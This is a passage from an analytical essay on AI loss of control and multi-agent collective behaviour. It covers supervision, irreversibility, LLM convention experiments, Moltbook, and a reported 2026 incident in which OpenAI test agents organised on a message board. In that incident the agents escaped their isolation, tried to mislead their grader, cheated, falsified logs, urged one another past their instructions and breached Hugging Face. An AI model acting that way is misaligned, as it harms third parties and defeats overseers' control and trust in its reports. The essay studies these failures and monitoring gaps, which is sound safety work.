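Christiano is more convincing about the story as written. If people starve while machines that faithfully serve them run the economy, something has gone badly wrong inside those machines, and Critch doesn't fully explain what. But Critch is right that a warning does not guarantee a response. The press warning about portfolio insurance did not prevent the 1987 crash. A warning of extinction would prompt a stronger response than a warning of falling share prices, provided people believed it in time.

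### Machines that supervise machines

If people are too slow, equally fast machines might do the supervising. This would address much of the worry that people would miss problems, since a program can watch every transaction. But Christiano argued in 2019 that a supervisor needs to understand more than the system it watches, at least about the tricks that system might use. Once AI systems outthink people, the supervisor has to be an AI system too, and training it could also produce a system that seeks influence.

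That objection is weaker against simple limits. The five-second trading pause during the 2010 flash crash required no understanding of the crash, and a rule of that kind has no goals of its own. But simple limits help only where stopping does little harm.

For more complex supervision, the supervisor's independence from the agents matters as much as its speed. Suppose agents perform a million tasks a day and make an error in 1 task in 1,000. A supervising program that misses 1 error in 100 lets through 10 errors a day. If it shares the agents' blind spots on a tenth of the errors, perhaps because both use the same model, it misses all of those and lets through about 109. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the rules of the market where agents trade, safety work on each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They too say this works only if the layers' weaknesses are largely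 uncorrelated. They also propose that people verify many of the agents' outputs before these affect the outside world, which would bring back the delay that competition tends to remove.

### What would make a failure irreversible

The catastrophic conclusion depends on the premise of irreversibility. Knight Capital met the other four premises in 2012. It automated for speed, lacked adequate checks, suffered a result that nobody wanted, and stopped it too late, but customers and other brokers carried on.

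People can reverse a failure if they can restore or replace the system before they run out of what it supplied. Suppose a city has an automated waterworks and enough stored water for three days. If the software fails, trained staff can run the pumps by hand within two days. Ten years later, those staff have retired and the company has removed the manual controls, so replacing the system would take three weeks. The software is as reliable as before, but a failure would now leave the city without its own water supply for 18 days. Neighbouring cities could send water, unless they used the same software and it had failed there too.

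Four conditions make recovery harder, and past failures mostly lacked them.

| Condition | What people lose | Why recovery was possible in a past case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependence | Time to manage without the system | In 2010 most people could do without share trading for an afternoon |
| Spread | Unaffected places that could help | CrowdStrike's faulty update reached less than 1% of Windows machines |
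| Destroyed alternatives | The skills and tools to replace it | Staff could reconnect Virginia's data centres by hand in 2024 |
| Resistance to shutdown | The ability to switch it off | Knight's router would have stopped if staff had disconnected it |

Past recoveries are therefore evidence that such failures can be reversed, but mainly in systems that people could still do without. The record also could not include a failure that left no one to record it, and it is short. Even if 30 comparable failures had all been reversible, the true rate of irreversible ones could still be as high as 1 in 10, because at that rate 30 recoveries in a row would happen about 4 per cent of the time.

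Even if no machine tried to preserve itself, people who depend on the companies could resist a shutdown, as they do in one of Critch's versions. Christiano made a similar point in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). If the world delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers, people would have no other way to get that work done, and the workers could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change. The lack of alternatives alone would make most governments hesitate, even if every worker obeyed a shutdown order.

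Weapons can do permanent harm without any of the four conditions. Critch describes two countries whose detection systems trigger total retaliation after any apparent attack. One system malfunctions, and everyone dies. In a second version, people read the warnings and give the orders, but the result is the same because they have instructions to retaliate.

Outside warfare, the slow and fast accounts of losing control depend on each other. A price spiral or a software fault is over quickly, and people can normally recover from it. Gradual automation could remove the staff, skills and spare equipment they need to do so. Kulveit and colleagues point out that this can start before the machines are ready, because people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Even a failure that lasted only an hour might then be impossible to repair.

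AI Impacts also records a doubt about whether deliberate steering has done much to help civilisation survive. If it has not, losing it might matter less than these stories suggest. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people did not need to steer the economy while it could not run without them. Once the economy no longer needed their work, people would lose that protection, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether the machines were as loyal as Christiano hoped.

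Companies and governments can measure some of this risk now. They can count the people who still know how to run a power station by hand, or switch off an automated service for a day and see whether the manual one works. Christiano warned that a large-scale effort to reduce dependence on fragile machines might be very expensive. If only one company paid for spare staff, it would be at a disadvantage, so regulators would probably have to require all its competitors to pay for them too.

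## Since 2025: when many AI agents behave as one

Critch's production web and the patchwork AGI described at Google DeepMind both depend on many machines being able to act together as one. Since 2025 researchers have tested this on groups of AI agents, with mixed results. The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.

Agents have some advantages over people in working together. A company can start a thousand copies of one agent, all with the same skills. The copies can share one memory, so what one learns is available to the rest, and they can exchange messages almost instantly. If one fails, the company can start another from the same files within moments, whereas a new employee may need months of training.

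These advantages come with risks. Copies of one agent tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote among nine of them may be little more reliable than a single answer. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that agents that learn from one another can also pick up harmful behaviour faster. If the group can easily replace any member, switching agents off one at a time may not stop it.

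### Automated firms and the number of agents in use

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes these advantages to their limit by imagining companies in which every worker and manager is an AI that can do almost anything a person can. Google could replace its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb what they learned. Patel expects such a company to run much more like the product of a single mind, because its employees would no longer have aims of their own. It could also copy a successful team, or its whole organisation, which human companies struggle to do.

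Patel is only 25 per cent sure that this is roughly right, and he sees limits to it. A company that planned everything internally could lose touch with its market, so it would still need profits and losses to correct it. Its shareholders would also know as little as they do now, while its AI managers would know almost everything. The conflict of interest that disappears inside the company in Patel's scenario would therefore return, in a worse form, between the company and its shareholders.

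A practical objection is that people remain a bottleneck as long as a company needs them. The Decoder reports that Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, but that human code review has already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. To do the work of 10,000 people, a staff of 100 can use at most 1 per cent of the labour each job used to take. If checking the agents' work takes 5 per cent, the same staff can do the work of only 2,000 people, however many agents they run. Patel's company has no human staff, so it avoids this limit, but it also has no human inside it to supervise the agents.

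Some developers already run very large numbers of agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. Monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about 370 a second. Anthropic said its AI was not yet working fully autonomously in any area of research and development the company had measured.

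These figures show how much activity people have to supervise, but not whether the agents form a group. A supermarket chain may have 30,000 customers in its shops at one moment without those customers acting together.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation can control every agent in its own system, but when those agents deal with other organisations' agents, it can control only its own.

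### Four tests for a collective actor

Four tests help to distinguish a collective actor from a crowd of similar programs.

| Test | Evidence that would meet it | What can look similar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | The state of the whole group forecasts what happens next better than its members do separately | Members reacting to the same news |
| Roles | Members do different jobs that fit together | Random differences between members |
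| Replacement | The pattern continues when new members take over | An outsider who keeps imposing the pattern |
| Goal | The group pursues an aim that nobody gave any member, and adjusts when something gets in the way | A purpose that an observer reads into the result |

A group can pass some of these tests and fail others. The aircraft carrier crews that Weick and Roberts studied have roles that fit together and keep working when their members change, but the navy gave them their goal.

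The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit provided a basis for such tests in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They define an agent as anything that has aims and some picture of the world, and acts on that picture to achieve those aims in a reasonably consistent way.

List and Pettit argue that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. Suppose three agents vote on whether to shut down a server. They should shut it down if and only if an alarm is genuine and the threat is serious.

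| | Is the alarm genuine? | Is the threat serious? | Shut down? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for a shutdown and rejects the shutdown itself. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all members equally and all questions alike can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

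The group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and accepting the conclusion that follows. It will then shut down the server even though two of its three members would vote against it. Someone who asked each agent in private whether to shut down the server would have wrongly predicted the group's decision.

This is a fairly low standard, since a well-run committee can meet it. List and Pettit were also writing mainly about organisations such as companies and courts, whose members know they belong to a group, whereas the agents in some of the AI experiments did not know that a group existed.

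### Conventions that nobody chose

Copies of a language model can settle on a shared convention without being told that they are part of a population. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 copies play a naming game. In each turn, a program paired two copies at random, and each copy chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy could see its own last five games but not who its partners had been.

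With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by round 15. The oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The groups also developed preferences that their members had not started with. In a version with only the letters Q and M, new copies of Llama 3.1 showed no clear preference, choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time. By their third game they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time, because the model reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Agents nearly always repeated a letter that had just worked, so M's small advantage grew into a bias that a safety test on a single new copy would have missed.

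The result also complicates Patel's picture of a company with a single mind, because these agents were copies of one model but made different choices as soon as they had different memories.

Next, the researchers took groups that had already agreed on a letter and added agents that always used the other one. In similar experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25 per cent was enough to change the convention. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. The 2 per cent figure represents one agent in groups of 48 that remembered only three games. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even when no committed agents were added.

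Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced the known ending. They also argued that the rules made agreement trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that every model they asked treated the game as having just one opponent. Such a model would recommend sticking with the first letter that worked. If all the agents did this, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. A memorised ending also wouldn't explain how a minority could overturn the convention.

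The reply is convincing about the biases and the reversals. The agreement is less impressive, because a simple mathematical model of the game, without any language model, converges in much the same way.

The experiment comes closest to meeting the goal test. The agents agreed as a group without being told to, but each was only trying to match its current partner, and nothing suggests that the group as a whole was pursuing agreement. The roles test does not apply, since every agent had the same job. The replacement test is unresolved, because agents that never change their letter are saboteurs, not ordinary newcomers.

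### Information that only the group holds

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested prediction and roles directly. In each game, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a whole number, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and were not told the size of their group. The only feedback after each round was whether the total was too high or too low.

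Copies that all reason the same way do badly at this task. If the target is 304 and all ten agents always guess the same number, their total can be 300 or 310 but never 304. They could reach the target if four agents guessed 31 while the other six stayed at 30, but they would have to settle on this split without communicating.

One of Riedl's measures compares the whole group with its members:

score = what the group's current error reveals about its later error − the sum of what each member's guess reveals about that error

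Suppose two agents each set a switch at random, and the group's result is whether the two switches differ. If the result stays the same in the next round, knowing it now gives one bit of information about the next result. Knowing only one switch's position gives none, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the two agents always copy each other and the result is their shared position, either switch gives the full bit, and the score is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A positive score therefore points to information that exists only in the combination, but a negative score doesn't rule out coordination, because overlapping information between agents can hide it.

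Riedl ran 200 games under each of three sets of instructions. The first explained only the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Under all three, the groups showed more joint information than shuffled versions of the data, in which Riedl had broken the links between agents. Only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed the test above individually, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling the 600 games, so the test could not reliably identify a coordinated group from that group's records alone.

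Personas gave the agents more stable differences, and instructing them to think about the other agents increased those differences further. The combined guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's later error only when the agents had this instruction. Even then, three agents' guesses predicted the error about as well as those of the best two among them, so the coordination was fairly simple.

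These groups pass the prediction test as a set, and those whose agents were told to think about the others also meet the roles test. But the experimenter supplied the personas, so the agents did not create all of their differences. The game set the goal, and no agents were replaced part-way through. Riedl cautions that joint information of this kind is not a sign of consciousness, since much simpler systems have it.

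Better coordination did not clearly improve results, as success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. Groups did better only when their members both overlapped and contributed something different.

Larger groups also did worse. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8 per cent. If a group of 3 succeeded 90 per cent of the time, a group of 15 would succeed about 77 per cent of the time. People also do worse at this game in larger groups.

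Other models failed differently. A small version of Llama mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Agents built on Qwen3, a model designed to reason at length, sometimes reasoned endlessly as they tried to reconcile their own strategy with feedback that depended on all the other agents. A company that makes a million copies of its best engineer would still need a way to divide the work among them.

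### Moltbook: a society of agents with people behind it

Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, invented a private language and declared humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity.

The security company Wiz then found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. People could also post directly under any agent's name. Anyone studying the site therefore had to work out which behaviour came from the agents.

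*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting autonomously from those influenced by people. OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, normally woke them every four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while prompts from a person will make the intervals less regular. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. A result below 0.5 counted as autonomous, and a result above 1 as human-influenced.

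Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent appeared autonomous and 54.8 per cent human-influenced, while the rest were unclear. Li also traced six widespread phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four began with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged another, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

Timing is an imperfect guide to human influence. A person can schedule posts at regular intervals, and an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons. An agent that posts every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among ten intervals, scores about 1.5, well inside the human-influenced range. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study, so it matters how the calculation treats that gap.

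Li used the shutdown as a check. Agents needed a person to reconnect them afterwards, and 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. This supports the view that irregular accounts had attentive owners. But neither promotional language nor the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts matched the timing, so the classification depends heavily on this one check. The percentages are rough estimates, though the security findings are also evidence against the most dramatic stories.

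Moltbook also had activity that looked like a coordinated swarm but that Li attributes to bot farming. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments, often within a second of one another. Their share fell to 0.5 per cent after the site intervened.

When agents did act alone, they barely interacted. Nearly 94 per cent of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment, and agents almost never reciprocated the comments they received. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise finds that agents hardly adapted to one another and that none had lasting influence. These findings count against the roles test, at least for a large crowd of agents with no common task.

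In a longer study, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed 184,909 active agents over eight months. The number active each week peaked near 124,000 and later fell by more than 90%. Throughout, interest in a post faded at nearly the same rate, roughly in proportion to its age. The pattern therefore outlasted most of the agents that had first produced it. But studies of people on Twitter have found almost the same rate, so the pattern may come more from how people and agents come across new posts than from any collective mind.

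De Marzo and colleagues also checked whether discussions grew like a cascade with a branching ratio of 1, in which each comment triggers one more on average. In such a cascade, reply chains are about twice as long in a discussion with four times as many comments. On Moltbook they were only about 15 per cent longer. The analysis left out discussions with 100 comments or more, which were less than half a per cent of posts but held about 62 per cent of all comments. It therefore provides little evidence about the largest discussions, where a cascade would matter most.

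None of these studies shows a group of Moltbook agents pursuing a goal of its own. Public posts are poor evidence either way, because they don't include the instructions an agent received. Investigators need those instructions, the agents' private messages and a record of what each agent did.

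## May to July 2026: the OpenAI agents that organised themselves and attacked Hugging Face

Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately wrote to one another on a message board they had made. About 700 of them went on to attack the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Unlike the researchers who studied Moltbook, the investigators had the agents' private messages and chains of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. Any claim about what an agent "believed" or "wanted" is an inference from these notes, which may not fully record how it reached a decision.

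Two accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report on its own investigation. The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about 400,000 dollars' worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it.

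### From a request for a file to an attack

On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It left a note on an internal service that supplied software to many agents, asking for the file. From the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. Over the following two months, agents got round the isolation meant to keep them apart and offline, and in July they tried to mislead the program that would grade them.

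By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. In one of these, ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that it could measure everything its models could do. It started tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for several days.

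On 8 July agents set up a message board again. That evening one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked for help on what became the main board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July an agent found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and shared them with the rest. The intrusion began the next morning.

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
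| --- | --- |
| 12 May, 17:06 | An agent leaves the first note asking others for help |
| 4 July, late | The shared service fails |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents re-establish a message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain secret data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
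| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins to stop the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of its source code. According to OpenAI, the agents went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

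Most of the attackers had stopped before Hugging Face shut them out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. The remaining agents kept taking data until the next day.

### The delays and the missed signs

The table shows how long each stage took.

| From | To | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First note | Alert on 19 July | 67 days 19 hours |
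| New message board | Alert on 19 July | 10 days 20 hours |
| First secrets taken from Hugging Face | Alert on 19 July | 8 days 7 hours |
| Alert on 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the test | 5 hours 34 minutes |

OpenAI's supervision time, counted from the first theft of secrets, was about 205 hours, and 97 per cent of it passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed anything. Responding faster after that would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion itself six days earlier. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

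After 13 July the agents turned to OpenAI's own research systems. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the stop, they took control of an underlying server and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI began stopping the test before it knew of any link to Hugging Face. It found the link on 20 July and published a statement, OpenAI (2026), the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the shared service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the outage, responders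 found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service.

OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. This is only a partial explanation, because responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests. They treated the problem as a break-in to one service, so they removed the exposed login details, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. NORAD and Knight Capital had likewise fixed the immediate fault. An agent reached the internet again less than 47 hours after OpenAI's repair, and the tests were not running for much of that time.

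If the staff had stopped the test on 27 June and investigated why agents were cooperating, they would have had two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. The company engaged outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings, but the independent investigation of the agents' behaviour hardly covered this early period. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their agreed scope formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the records they saw were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the company's own investigation.

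### How the agents divided the work

About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of one research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards.

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, an agent arrived with the same task but a much larger budget of computing time. PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to the new agent, which became the group's best-known coordinator. The coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

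The coordinator was not in command, however. It sent roughly 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active, and its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and the coordinator appears to have stopped paying attention when the attack produced nothing it could use.

The agents marked shared tools with an "owner" and used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid disrupting one another. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but was reluctant to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It looked up what the group had done before, announced a countdown to give others time to veto the plan, and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

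The rules also failed, because the agents could veto a risky step only in name. One agent proposed such a step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

Some conventions spread without anyone planning them. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent ever used it. About five hours later another agent independently created its own because the main board had become too crowded. This mailbox received messages, and other agents copied the idea. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, several began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents did so, in 429 messages, although one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

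Some agents risked their own tasks for the group by running experiments that could produce information others wanted but might leave them unable to finish. On 9 July, one agent volunteered to try to restart its own virtual computer so that the others could learn from the result. It never reported back, and within ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. The coordinator later appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left. When one recruit tried to delay, it was told that its own score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. It appears to have gone ahead.

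### 194 hours of reading

The agents posted over 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. If a person needed ten seconds for each, reading them all would take

70,000 × 10 = 700,000 seconds, or about 194 hours

This is nearly five working weeks. The main board had been active for only about 121 hours, so a new item arrived every six seconds on average, and one person reading day and night would have fallen further and further behind. Ten seconds per item is also optimistic, because the messages were long strings of abbreviations that made little sense without their context, and several thousand of the items were files.

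The amount of material does not explain why OpenAI missed the attack, because someone could have learned that something was wrong by reading a sample. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 per cent of the messages and files concerned the attack, so five items picked at random would have had a 99 per cent chance of including at least one about it (1 − 0.4⁵). OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach.

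Working out who did what, and why, was a much larger job, because Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent logs, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the AI analysts lying, but are not confident that they would have noticed.

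Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had records of a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 per cent of the logs. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but more careful falsification would have been harder to find. The counts of agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the descriptions of motives and teamwork depend heavily on AI analysts whose work people could only partly check.

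### Why the agents did it

Many of the agents wrote in their chains of thought that Hugging Face was outside their instructions, and some asked whether the attack was ethical. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This evidence contradicted an earlier description in Fortune (2026), which said in July that the agents did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task.

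That agent gave two of the causes that OpenAI later reported. The first part of its excuse was often accurate. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks may be impossible to complete in the intended way.

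OpenAI's models had failed at these impossible tasks many times before, so the tasks cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI had trained the research model differently. The company wanted it to persist with difficult work and to collaborate with other agents, and the model rarely gave up. Agents that reasoned more were more likely to find the board and join in.

Training had also rewarded some bad behaviour. In one exercise, an agent earned a reward for an answer it had copied from a place it was not supposed to reach. When OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that attempts to explore off-limits systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both become more frequent. The model had also been in training while the first message board existed, so its copies may have learned to look for one.

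These findings show that the habits grew during training, but not how much each contributed to the attack. Measuring those contributions would require a comparison with a similar model trained differently, and OpenAI has not reported one. The question was also outside the scope of the independent investigation.

Agents also adopted goals from one another, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. In one exchange, an agent held off running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI had trained its models to take requests from fellow agents through an approved tool, but they did not reliably distrust requests that arrived another way.

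The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the correct answers to their tasks by cheating. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected the grader to check how they had found the answers, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to pass that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting the answers they already had.

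### One mind, a tribe or many copies

The best evidence that the agents acted together is how quickly they switched to attacking Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. The share rose rapidly from about 20 per cent once an agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

That figure covers only agents that had already chosen to stay with the group. Of the agents that used the board, about 700 in 1,200, or 58 per cent, took part in the attack, although some of the others had finished before it began. Most of the agents in the test never used the board. If OpenAI started 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" could mean, only 6 per cent used it.

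Members of the group also disagreed. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen login details but decided against shutting down or deleting Hugging Face's servers. A third asked the group for permission to email a researcher whose data it wanted. Another agent vetoed the email as manipulation of a real person, and the third agent obeyed. Scruples like these rarely changed what agents did. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

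Other conflicts were about work. Agents overwrote one another's files, and one complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause. OpenAI concluded that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence".

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who runs an organisation campaigning for a moratorium on AI development, compares an AI swarm to a colony of bees. He says that bees have a hive mind, or "may even be better viewed as having one single mind", because everything they do serves the colony.

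The comparison fits the volunteers who risked their tasks, but not the reasons most agents gave. AI analysts sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives, and nobody checked the sorting carefully.

| Stated reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
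| Shared tools or login details | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Unlike a bee, each agent had its own task to pass. Nearly all of the agents thought the attack might help with a problem of their own, and only about a fifth mentioned the group.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, prefers the word "tribe" to "swarm". He argues that members of a swarm only react to their neighbours, as birds in a flock do, while human tribes also have shared norms, ideals that justify personal sacrifice, and institutions that outlast individual members. He sees all three in the agents' commands, volunteers and signed messages. He considers a tribe a more powerful form of organisation than a swarm, and one that may work against people.

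Morris's description accounts for more of the evidence than the comparison with a bee colony does, especially the countdown before the shared file was restored. But he also writes that the agents were becoming conscious of themselves as a community, and there is no way to tell that from the logs. Models learn to write from human texts, so their use of words such as "altruistic" and "sacrifice" is weak evidence of anything resembling human feeling. Morris also says that the group's culture emerged spontaneously. Nobody designed it, but OpenAI had trained the model to collaborate and had unintentionally rewarded it for doing so through improvised channels.

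A less anthropomorphic reading is that the agents tended to reach the same decisions because nearly all of them were copies of one model, stuck on similar tasks, trying to get past the same grader and reading the same board. This could also explain how they understood messages that baffled human readers. On this view, 700 agents joined the attack because they responded alike to similar conditions, much as many portfolio insurers did when they sold shares on the same day in 1987.

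Shared software cannot explain the division of labour, because if the agents had all reacted identically, all 700 would have done the same job. Dividing the work took messages, assignments and rules. Many of the volunteers believed that the grader would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. One with a very large budget left wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It still had nothing to gain by volunteering, but a model trained to help fellow agents might agree to such a request without any sense of belonging to a tribe.

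The attackers therefore qualify as a collective mind in the functional sense for most of 11 July, because they shared what they learned, divided the work and acted together against Hugging Face. On the tests for a collective actor, they do well on roles, but nearly every member already had the group's main aim individually. The evidence on replacement is mixed. Activity fell sharply after the leading coordinators stopped on 12 July, although many ordinary members stopped at the same time. By 13 July a different agent was coordinating much of the remaining work.

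### Forecasts of a more capable swarm

OpenAI expects criminals and other attackers to build groups like this deliberately and make them more sophisticated. It also says that other developers' models, including some that anyone can download, will soon have similar abilities. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also forecast a more capable swarm. Matt Chessen, a technical expert at RAND, told CBS News that swarms can already do more than people can monitor and supervise.

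Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains cybersecurity staff, is less worried. He told CBS News that television and the internet had also seemed dangerous at first, and he is confident that people can keep control of AI if they regulate who has access to it and how they use it. The comparison is weak because an AI agent, unlike a television, can look for ways round the restrictions placed on it.

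A better reason for scepticism is that the attack required impossible tasks, very large budgets, reduced safeguards and a shared service that let separate agents find one another. OpenAI reports from early experiments that agents running with the instructions and software of its ordinary products can be over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. More capable agents might also have been less likely to attack Hugging Face, since they would have had no reason to do so if they had understood the grader correctly.

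But a hundredfold reduction does not remove the danger when agents share what they find. In this incident, it would have left about seven attackers instead of 700, and it took only one agent to find the login details and post them for the rest. The reduction also depends on the operator wanting safeguards. Someone who builds a swarm to attack others would leave them out, and could give the agents a goal that the attack actually serves.

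## Since August 2026: attempts to keep large groups of agents under supervision

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI promised safeguards that would act as fast as its agents. Others called for smaller groups of agents, outside inspectors or slower development. Whether humans could do the supervising depends on how many agents one person can oversee, a question robotics researchers have studied for more than twenty years.

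### How many agents one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this number the "fan-out". A robot can work alone for a while before its performance drops too far, and then a person has to spend some time putting it right:

fan-out = time left alone ÷ attention time + 1

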